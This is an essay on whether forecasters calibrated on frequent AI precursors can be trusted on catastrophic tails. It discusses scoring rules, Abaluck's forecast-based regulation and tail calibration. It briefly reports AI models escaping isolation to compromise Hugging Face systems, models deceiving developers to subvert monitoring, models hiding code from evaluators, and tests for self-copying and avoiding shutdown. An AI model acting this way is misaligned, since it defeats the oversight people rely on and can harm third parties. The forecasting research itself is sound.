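# Whether good calibration on frequent AI precursors implies calibration on catastrophic tails

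## Precursors, catastrophes and what it means to be calibrated

Forecasts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how likely AI is to cause, or help people cause, extreme harm. Regulators and AI companies want to act on these estimates, so they need some way of knowing whose to believe. Weather forecasters earn trust by issuing hundreds of forecasts a year and being right about as often as they said they would be, but forecasters of AI catastrophes cannot build such a record. Some people have therefore proposed judging them on smaller, more frequent AI events, such as security incidents, and treating a good record on these as support for their estimates of catastrophe.

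### Catastrophes and precursors

A catastrophe is a rare event of extreme harm, such as an AI-enabled attack with mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives no numerical threshold. It defines an "AI disaster" as one that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The more harm a definition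 requires, the fewer events there are to check forecasts against.

A precursor is an event short of catastrophe that happens, or resolves one way or the other, often enough that we can score forecasts of it. It need not be an early stage of a disaster, despite the name.

The plainest example is an AI incident, which Perset and Aranda define as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights or property. One occurred during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

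A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. For example, a model might give working instructions for growing a dangerous virus to a user who turns out to be a safety tester. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "hazards", their term for potential harm. California requires developers to report some near misses within 15 days, even if nobody gets hurt. For instance, they must report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Older industries have long experience with such reporting, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine case studies in safety-critical industries.

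A threshold crossing need not involve any harm. AI companies set levels of dangerous capability in advance and test whether a new model has reached them. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet its "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Two weeks later, it confirmed that Astra had met that level. A model does so when it can independently find and exploit previously unknown software flaws across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

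### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

A hypothetical forecaster, Ada, makes 200 forecasts of the form "this AI company will report a security incident next month" and gives each a probability of 10%. If about 20 come true, Ada is well calibrated, because the stated probability matches the frequency. Chance alone would move the count by about four in either direction, so 17 or 24 would be consistent with good calibration, but 60 would mean that Ada's probabilities were far too low. A forecaster who uses many different probabilities has to pass the same test at each one. For example, about three in ten of the events given 30% should happen.

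Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single incident neither confirms nor refutes a 10% forecast of it, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. Ada gave every company the same number, so nobody could tell from her forecasts which ones to worry about. Suppose a second forecaster, Ben, gives 40% to 40 of the same 200 cases and 2.5% to the other 160. Sixteen of the 40 come true, and four of the 160. Ben is as well calibrated as Ada, but Ben's forecasts are sharper, meaning that they lie further towards yes or no. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

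They call a forecaster like Ada, who always gives the long-run average, "climatological". In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, they compared a climatological forecaster with an ideal one, who knew the current state of an imaginary atmosphere. Both passed a standard calibration check with essentially the same result.

Accuracy is a separate property, the closeness of forecasts to what actually happened, and people often measure it by counting right calls. A third forecaster, Cora, says 0% every time and is right in 180 cases out of 200, or 90%. Ada and Ben get the same score if any forecast below 50% counts as a "no". Cora is still badly calibrated, because 20 of the events she called impossible took place.

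### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules are a better way to judge forecasts than counting correct calls because they grade the probability itself. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the two that matter most here. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. Suppose that on 18 August 2026 someone had given a 70% probability that OpenAI would confirm Astra as Critical by the end of September. OpenAI did, so the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If September had ended without a confirmation, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49.

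The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −log 0.7, or about 0.36. It would have scored −log 0.3, or about 1.20, if the confirmation had not come. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The forecaster's logarithmic score is 4.6, on a scale with no upper limit. Cora's logarithmic score is infinite because she gave 0% to events that occurred.

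Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.25, and hedging below 70% also worsens it.

Here is how the three imaginary forecasters compare on the same 200 events:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Right calls | Calibrated | Average Brier score |
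|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% for all 200 | 180 | Yes | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% for 40, 2.5% for 160 | 180 | Yes | 0.0675 |
| Cora | 0% for all 200 | 180 | No | 0.100 |

Waghmare and Ziegel show that an average score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. Uncertainty is 0.090 for every forecaster here. Ada's miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, Ben's discrimination lowers his score by 0.0225, and Cora's miscalibration raises hers by 0.010. A good average score can therefore come from calibration, discrimination, or easy questions, and anyone who cites a forecaster's record as grounds for trust should say which of these explains it.

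### Abaluck's proposal

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposed a system of regulation that would rely on records of this kind. Many existing schemes call for safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous capability. Abaluck objects that demonstrated capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after the dangerous change has taken place, whereas a forecast could give earlier warning.

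Under the plan, a government agency or an outside body builds several forecasting systems, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of leading AI models. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab (the companies building the most capable models). They run in sealed environments to protect trade secrets, and release only their probabilities and explanations that only regulators can open. Each evaluator independently estimates the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the lab carries on as planned.

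When the probability passes a set level, regulators step in. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause frontier development and conduct a human audit, then end the pause once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen. Abaluck leaves the level for separate analysis, but considers immediate action necessary if the risk of human extinction within a year exceeds 10%. Much would then depend on the accuracy of one forecast, since a forecast that was too high could halt useful work for no reason, and one that was too low would not prompt regulators to act.

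Abaluck wants each forecast to be as exact as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, markets where people bet on future events. The worked example concerns a biological attack and a future OpenAI model:

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general programming access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
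| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The safeguards in the first row include training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and checking the identity of customers who ask about high-risk biology. If OpenAI puts them in place, the condition fails, and a conditional forecast usually isn't scored when its condition fails. The last row would be hard to settle even after the fact, because investigators would have to work out what the attackers could have done without the model.

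Abaluck then applies the same template to "validation events", which are to "resolve often enough to test calibration". The list has five entries:

- release dates of models
- benchmark results of models not yet released
- security incidents short of disaster
- signs that a model can copy itself and keep running without human help
- results on tests of persuasion

All of these count as precursors in the sense defined above, though a release date only just does.

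The persuasion tests in Abaluck's proposal might measure whether a model with a fixed budget can get people to buy a product or to exercise that day. For biology, Abaluck lists safety failures short of disaster, and benchmarks on virology and on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Another group of tests concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Abaluck suggests repeating the exercise on larger models to see whether evaluators can predict the speedup.

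The validation events also serve to show whether inside access gives the evaluators an edge over prediction markets and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). Release dates suit that purpose well because a lab's own notes should reveal them, but they have very little to do with how an epidemic starts. A biosecurity failure is much closer to the disaster in the contract, and probably rarer. Abaluck presents all these tests as steps to complete before concluding that models can forecast catastrophic risk, but does not separately argue that passing them would be enough.

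### Why the catastrophe forecast goes unscored

Suppose one evaluator gives the GPT-7 contract a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%. That tenfold difference could easily decide whether regulators act. If OpenAI releases the model and no attack happens by June 2029, the Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The lower estimate scores slightly better, as it would 99 times out of 100 even if 1% were exactly right. If the attack does happen, the higher estimate scores better, but only after a million people have died, and regulators needed to know which evaluator to believe before the release.

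Collecting more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps. Ada's record contains 200 forecasts at 10%. If a well-calibrated forecaster made 200 forecasts at 1%, each about a separate million-death disaster, about two of those disasters would happen.

There is also no past record to consult. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the risk of extinction from AI has no such class, while granting that this is a matter of degree. The attack in Abaluck's contract is less extreme than extinction but poses a similar problem, since the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats even the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come.

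Another difficulty is that, under the regulation, the forecasts that matter most would be among the least likely to be tested. A high forecast is supposed to stop the release, and if it does, the contract's condition is never met and the forecast lapses.

That leaves the forecaster's precursor record, which is all of its scored forecasts of precursors. Using this record to judge the catastrophe estimate assumes transfer, meaning that reliability on precursors carries over to catastrophes. Transfer has its own premises, including one about calibration in the tail, the rare and extreme end of the range of outcomes. If an evaluator's probabilities for release dates, benchmark results and security incidents have matched how often those things happened, does that show that its probability for an attack killing a million people is also reliable?

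## The argument from a good record to a trusted catastrophe estimate

A good precursor record supports a catastrophe estimate only if four premises hold:

1. The record shows skill, and not just easy questions.
2. The forecaster uses the same method, and is as honest, when estimating the catastrophe.
3. Precursors and catastrophes have causes in common.
4. The conditions under which the forecaster earned the record persist.

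### Skill or easy questions

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why scores can show forecasters' relative skill even when nobody knows the true probabilities. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term depends only on the event, so it cancels out when two forecasters answer the same questions, and any lasting gap between their scores comes from their errors. In one example, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 percentage points has about a 75% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20 points.

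Scores on different sets of questions don't allow this comparison, because a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on events that are 50% likely and 0.0099 on events that are 1% likely.

Even a fair forecasting contest measures skill only on the kinds of question it includes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend the tournaments that made superforecasters famous, but report that the organisers chose questions about events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely. They add that nobody had tested whether selecting and training forecasters in the same way would produce teams that could forecast much rarer events.

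### Method and honesty

Regulators can at least check that the same AI model, with the same access and instructions, produced both the precursor forecasts and the catastrophe estimate. They can't check a human expert's reasoning this way. But the same model may still get its answers in different ways. For example, it can look up a release date in the lab's notes, but not the date of a biological attack.

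There is also a reasonable case for expecting forecasters to be honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews ways of getting truthful answers that nobody can check, and notes that proper scoring rules still work when scoring is unlikely. If a forecast has only a 5% chance of being scored, every expected score is a twentieth of what it would be if scoring were certain, but forecasters still get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

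The chance that a catastrophe forecast will be scored depends on whether the catastrophe happens. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and pays once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the adviser does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever the true risk. Similarly, few experts will care about a forecasting reward that arrives after a catastrophic pandemic.

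A forecaster who cares less about scores received after a catastrophe has an incentive to report a probability below their true belief. Suppose that belief is p, and a score after a catastrophe matters w times as much to the forecaster as a score in normal times. The report with the best weighted expected Brier score is then pw / (pw + 1 − p). Someone who believes 1%, and gives a score after the catastrophe a tenth of the usual weight, does best by reporting about 0.1%.

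The people who choose AI evaluators can create the same pressure as prize money. If an agency scores the catastrophe forecasts along with the rest and keeps the evaluators with the best scores, every year without a catastrophe will favour those that gave lower numbers. Scoring may also push estimates up. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that logarithmic scoring encourages forecasters to give higher estimates because it heavily penalises a tiny probability that turns out wrong.

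In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose "reciprocal scoring" as a way to score such forecasts early. Teams of proven forecasters try to predict each other's median answer, so they can be scored within days. This rewards agreement, and Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share a misconception. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for answers that nobody can verify and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend them yet.

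### Shared causes and lasting conditions

A lab with poor containment is more likely to have both small escapes and a disastrous one. A forecaster who can tell which labs have poor containment should therefore predict both more accurately. Karger and colleagues similarly expect well-chosen early indicators to help predict long-run risks, especially "once we know which forecasters got the early questions right". Tetlock and colleagues point to COVID-19, which gave many warning signals that grew much stronger in the autumn of 2019.

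Karger and colleagues say that nobody knows how fast the links between early indicators and later outcomes will fade. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record should not change anyone's mind, because the two kinds of event are too different. The example shows that even an excellent record can be irrelevant to a new forecast. It doesn't settle whether a good record on AI security incidents supports an estimate of AI catastrophe, because those events are surely more alike than elections and alien landings.

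Abaluck's evaluators would look no more than a year ahead and would keep updating their forecasts, so conditions would have less time to change. If new AI models began to behave differently, the precursor forecasts might go wrong first, and regulators would see the scores get worse.

However, the regulation would change the conditions. A lab loses nothing from a high estimate during a trial period, but once a high estimate can halt its work, it has a reason to hide information. Abaluck foresees this and proposes audits and penalties for wilful concealment, including criminal liability. AI models might also hide code from evaluators. Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely, so evaluators should allow for it in their forecasts. A record from the trial period would not show how well they can do that.

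### Two forecasters with the same record

Let C be an AI-assisted biological attack that kills a million people within the next year. Let A be a serious precursor in the same year, say a confirmed failure of a lab's biosecurity safeguards. The attack either comes in a year with such a failure or in a year without one, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A).

P(C|A) means the probability of C given that A occurs. It and P(C|not A) are conditional catastrophe probabilities. Here are two imaginary forecasters, Dora and Emil:

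| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(C given A) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| P(C given not A) | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| P(C) | 0.000208 | 0.018 |

Dora puts the risk of the attack at about 1 in 4,800, while Emil puts it at about 1 in 56, roughly 87 times higher. A regulator might ignore Dora's estimate but would probably act on Emil's.

Suppose two forecasters disagree about the probability of catastrophe but are both calibrated on the precursor, which happens in one year out of five. If they both forecast 20% every year, they each get a Brier score of 0.64 in years when it happens and 0.04 in years when it doesn't, for an average of 0.16. More of these precursor forecasts would never separate them, because the score doesn't include their catastrophe estimates.

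The alternative is to wait and see whether the catastrophe happens. A year without one has a probability of 0.999792 if Dora is right and 0.982 if Emil is, so it favours Dora by a factor, called a likelihood ratio, of about 1.018. The ratios multiply from year to year, and a combined ratio of 20 would be fairly strong evidence. Reaching 20 would take ln 20 / ln(0.999792 / 0.982) years, or about 167 years without a catastrophe. Keeping track of which years had a precursor would shorten the wait by about a year. Even if the precursor happened every year, the wait would be 60 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is unrealistic for AI.

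Dora and Emil's shared record can still help set an upper limit on the probability of the attack. If the attack could only happen in a year with a safeguard failure, its probability could not exceed P(A), so anyone who trusted the record could rule out estimates above 20%. A precursor closer to the catastrophe would set a tighter limit, but it would happen less often, which leaves fewer forecasts to score.

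The "not A" half of the formula supplies 44% of Emil's total but only 4% of Dora's, so much of their disagreement is about attacks that come without this warning.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same formula to show how much a neglected branch can matter. In one of their branches the argument behind an estimate is sound, and in the other it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe given that it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

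Dora's estimate is vulnerable in the same way. If her reasoning has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the attack has a 5% chance of happening in that case, the total probability rises from about 0.0002 to 0.0007. The same adjustment would hardly change Emil's estimate.

### Do bad records count for more than good ones?

One reply is that precursor records are more useful for finding bad forecasters than good ones, because a good record only removes a reason for distrust. Hickman (2024), replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, sees value in tracking who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run. Hickman suggests that if the pace of progress keeps surprising someone, perhaps we shouldn't trust them when they say AI is all hype.

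We should expect this asymmetry on statistical grounds. Suppose 30% of forecasters give reliable catastrophe estimates, and 90% of those have good precursor records, as do 60% of the rest. A good record then raises the chance that a forecaster is reliable from 30% to 39%, while a bad record lowers it to about 10%. I made up these figures, but a good record will always be weak evidence if most unreliable forecasters have one too.

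Hickman infers more than the asymmetry supports. Hickman takes it as a good sign that the Metaculus community understands the mechanisms at work if the forecasting website is right about the pace of AI progress more often than others. That may be true of the mechanisms of progress, but Dora and Emil could both have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still disagree about what a biological attacker would do with the model.

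The other half of the argument also has exceptions. Suppose Emil's conditional probabilities are correct, and a third forecaster, Finn, shares them but gives the precursor a 40% chance. Finn's average Brier score on the precursor is 0.20, worse than Dora's 0.16. Yet Finn estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.026, which is 44% too high, while Dora's estimate is too low by a factor of 87. A regulator who rejected Finn's forecasts and relied on Dora's because of their scores would be making a serious mistake.

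This could easily happen in practice. A virologist might know a great deal about how a pathogen spreads but be bad at predicting when labs will release their models. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb makes a stronger claim: under some distributions, a good record on yes-or-no questions is likely to indicate worse performance. He measures performance by gains and losses, which depend on how large an event is as well as on whether it happens. Someone who always says no, like Cora, may miss the one event that does nearly all the damage. It doesn't follow that AI forecasters with bad records are better at estimating the risk of catastrophe.

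It matters why a forecaster did badly. An evaluator that keeps underestimating what new models can do will probably also underestimate what attackers could do with them, but repeated errors about release dates may be limited to release dates.

### Choosing precursors with conditional trees

If some precursors are much more informative than others, it makes sense to choose those whose outcomes would most change the catastrophe estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has developed a method for this. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each gave a probability, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change it a lot, and said what the new probability would be if each one happened.

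These events form a conditional tree when arranged by date. Each fork is an event that may or may not happen, and each path ends in its own extinction estimate. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information". With C now standing for extinction and A for one of the events, this is

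P(A) × D(P(C|A), P(C)) + P(not A) × D(P(C|not A), P(C)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probability is from the old one. A question scores well if the answer could move the estimate a long way and has a fair chance of doing so. Karger and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would make extinction look far likelier but has a minuscule probability. Deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more probable but barely change the risk.

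Dividing the value of information by its maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove. For the safeguard failure in the earlier example, that share is about 15% for Dora and 6% for Emil. Their estimates would still differ 50-fold if the failure happened and 1,000-fold if it didn't.

These are some of the superforecasters' average answers:

| Event | Chance of it happening | Extinction estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
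|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, free movement or the internet | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| By 2030, a costly incident leads developers or experts to conclude that a top lab's AI was deceptive | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
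| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

The purchasing question would suit a calibration test well because it is uncertain and resolves soon. But these forecasters would learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer, and the same is probably true of many release dates and benchmark results. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the project's questions to the public, so that anyone can start a record on them.

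*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a different FRI project, which brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. One of the most informative questions due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar group would find models with dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Abaluck's list of validation events also includes signs of self-copying, which looks like a better choice than release dates.

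The rankings are shaky. The question about AI cutting people off ranks where it does because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Three of the other seven would not have changed their estimates. With so few people, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

People also find it hard to keep conditional probabilities consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts extinction at one in a million, gives a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent because the path through the cyberattack alone has a probability of 1% × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. McCaslin and colleagues built a check for this error into their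 survey and asked people to revise answers that failed it.

A consistent set of numbers can still be wrong, as either Dora's or Emil's must be. Value of information depends on the probabilities forecasters say they would hold after learning each answer, and a precursor record doesn't test those probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether people change their minds as they said they would. That would test how well people predict their own changes of mind, but not whether those changes are right.

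Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use market prices instead of stated beliefs in *CruxBench*. They asked eight AI models to propose questions bearing on 293 Polymarket contracts, then compared each contract's average price in the 24 hours before and after the answer came in. The best model's questions yielded 0.016 bits of information on average, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random and 0.129 for the best moments in hindsight. Newer models may well do better, because scores were strongly correlated with general capability.

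Small differences in wording mattered a lot. One contract was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it caught a large price movement. Another model's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged, but the charges came four days later, after the price had already moved.

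Market prices are a useful check when traders can expect to collect their winnings. Nobody could collect on human extinction, so a market price for it would have the same problem as Lehmann's bankrupt firm.

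## What scores and calibration tests can show about the tail

A good forecasting record on precursors is most likely to carry over to catastrophes when the two are the same kind of event and differ only in size. AI security incidents, measured by damage in dollars, are an example. An incident that costs $1 million is a precursor, while one that costs more than $1 billion passes the property-damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A forecaster can cover the whole scale by giving a probability distribution for the damage instead of a single probability. Each small incident then tests part of the same forecast that covers the catastrophe.

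Even in this case, a forecaster can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong about the largest events.

### Calibration over a whole distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that a forecaster gives to damage of y or less, and let Y be the damage that occurs. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is F(Y). If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that the next incident would cost $5 million or less, and it cost exactly $5 million, the PIT is 0.9.

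A forecaster is probabilistically calibrated if the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u from 0 to 1.

If forecasts are calibrated, one outcome in ten should land in each tenth of the forecast distribution. Statisticians usually check this with a histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values, which should be flat.

Auto-calibration is stricter. It requires that

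P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Across all the occasions when a forecaster issued a particular distribution, the outcomes should follow that distribution. Probabilistic calibration instead pools all the forecasts, so errors in one direction can cancel errors in the other.

### How often and how bad

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for extreme outcomes. They choose a high threshold t and ask for two things as t rises towards the largest possible outcome:

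- **Occurrence:** P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] approaches 1. The top is how often outcomes pass the threshold, and the bottom is the average forecast probability that they will.
- **Severity:** among outcomes that pass the threshold, the values of (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) become evenly spread between 0 and 1. This is the PIT again, applied only to the part of the forecast above t.

A forecaster who meets both conditions when all the forecasts are pooled is probabilistically tail calibrated. Tail auto-calibration requires the same conditions to hold for each forecast distribution separately.

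If the forecasts gave an average chance of 2% that an incident would cost more than $100 million, and 6% of incidents did, the occurrence ratio is 3, meaning these incidents were three times as common as forecast. A forecaster whose tail probabilities are all a tenth of what they should be would fail this check but still pass the other check, because the forecasts would be right about how bad large incidents are when they happen but would predict far too few of them.

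A bank's value-at-risk is a loss limit that it expects to exceed rarely, say on one trading day in 100. Nolde and Ziegel's *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) describes how regulators test these limits by counting the days on which losses exceed them. Two banks could each set a limit of $10 million and exceed it on 10 days out of 1,000, with one losing $11 million on each of those days and the other losing $1 billion. Both would have exactly the expected number of breaches, because the count doesn't depend on how large the losses are.

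International banking rules have since moved to expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the limit. One reason, according to *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018), is that value-at-risk does not capture these larger losses. Counting breaches does not test expected shortfall, a criticism that *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2017) also reports. No scoring rule works for expected shortfall alone, but Nolde and Ziegel explain that regulators can score it together with value-at-risk. That still requires some days on which the bank's losses exceeded the limit.

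An AI forecaster could be in the same position as the second bank. Correct forecasts of how many incidents will cost over $1 million give no information about how many of those will cost over $1 billion.

### Errors that cancel in the body but not in the tail

Allen and colleagues prove that auto-calibration implies tail auto-calibration. They also prove that probabilistic calibration, the kind people usually check, does not imply probabilistic tail calibration.

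Their counterexample is an "unfocused" forecaster, adapted from Gneiting and colleagues. Suppose severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The forecaster tosses a coin before each forecast. If it lands heads, the forecast is an even spread from 0 to 2, which is too high. If it lands tails, the forecast is an even spread from −1 to 1, which is too low.

The PIT is Y/2 on heads, so these values fill the lower half of the histogram evenly. On tails it is (Y + 1)/2, which fills the upper half. The full histogram is flat, so the forecaster passes the standard test.

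About 1% of outcomes exceed a threshold of 0.99. The forecaster gives this a probability of 50.5% on heads and 0.5% on tails. The average is 25.5%, so the occurrence ratio is about 0.04 instead of 1. The two errors no longer cancel because the heads forecast is 49.5 percentage points too high, while the tails forecast can't go below zero and so can be at most one point too low.

The problem can get worse further into the tail. Suppose severity follows a bell curve, and each forecast is an equal mix of the true curve and a copy shifted one standard deviation up or down. The PIT histogram is still flat, but the average forecast probability of exceeding three standard deviations above the mean is about five times too high. At five standard deviations, it is about 28 times too high.

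Real forecasts can fail in the same way. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections to the same weather model, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. Both were well calibrated overall. The logistic version had too light a tail and was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The extreme value version did much better, though it still failed one of the tests at the lowest threshold. Yet the logistic version's average score was about 1% better, so choosing by score would have meant using the version that underestimated extreme rain.

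Forecasters can find this kind of error only if they test for it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the occurrence and severity checks to forecasts of extreme heat, where the usual checks might miss overconfidence.

### Calibrated, but unable to recognise danger

Like Ada, a forecaster can be calibrated in the tail and still be unable to tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

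Allen and colleagues describe a world in which conditions vary, and a number Δ measures how safe they are. Given Δ, the probability that severity exceeds t is e^(−Δt). Averaged over all conditions, this probability is (1 + t/4)^(−4). A "climatological" forecaster ignores Δ and always forecasts this average.

At a severity of 16, the average is 0.16%. The true probabilities are very different:

| Conditions | True probability of exceeding 16 | Climatological forecast |
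|---|---|---|
| Typical (Δ = 1) | 1 in 9 million | 0.16% |
| Dangerous (Δ = 0.25) | 1.8% | 0.16% |

About 2% of the time, conditions are at least as dangerous as those in the second row, and the forecast is at least 11 times too low. The rest of the time, it is usually far too high. The forecaster is still auto-calibrated, and therefore tail auto-calibrated, because it always issues the same forecast and outcomes match that forecast on average. A regulator deciding whether to stop a particular release could not use the forecast to judge whether that release was unusually dangerous.

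The remedy is to sort the cases into groups by what was known beforehand and repeat the tail checks in each group. Allen and colleagues simulated a million outcomes and sorted them into three groups by Δ. An ideal forecaster, who knew Δ, passed in all three, and the climatological forecaster clearly failed. Allen and colleagues suggest ranking forecasters by how much information they stay calibrated on in such tests. An agency could group AI incidents by the lab's containment practices or the model's capabilities.

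Stratifying requires a lot of data, though. About 400 of the rainfall cases were above the highest threshold, 15 mm, so splitting them into three equal groups would have left over 130 in each. An agency with 200 AI incidents would have only one in the top 0.5%.

### The trouble with an unobserved tail

Auto-calibration guarantees a calibrated tail because it requires F(y) to be right for every y, including values larger than anyone has seen. But this also means that regulators can't establish that a forecaster is auto-calibrated without already knowing that its tail is right.

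Suppose two forecasters assign the same probabilities to all damage up to $1 billion and the same total probability to anything larger. One thinks damage above $1 billion will hardly ever reach $2 billion, and the other thinks it will often reach $100 billion. If no incident in the record has cost more than $1 billion, both forecasters have the same PIT values, so no calibration test can distinguish them.

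A record without catastrophes puts some limit on their frequency. After 200 independent incidents with none above $1 billion, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a probability higher than about 1.5% per incident. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 incidents with none above $1 billion, and the risk per incident would have to stay the same throughout.

Going further requires an assumption about the form of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large outcomes, provides one. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which is described by two numbers, its scale and its shape. If this holds for both the outcomes and the forecasts, Allen and colleagues show that a forecaster with the right occurrence ratio also needs the right scale and shape.

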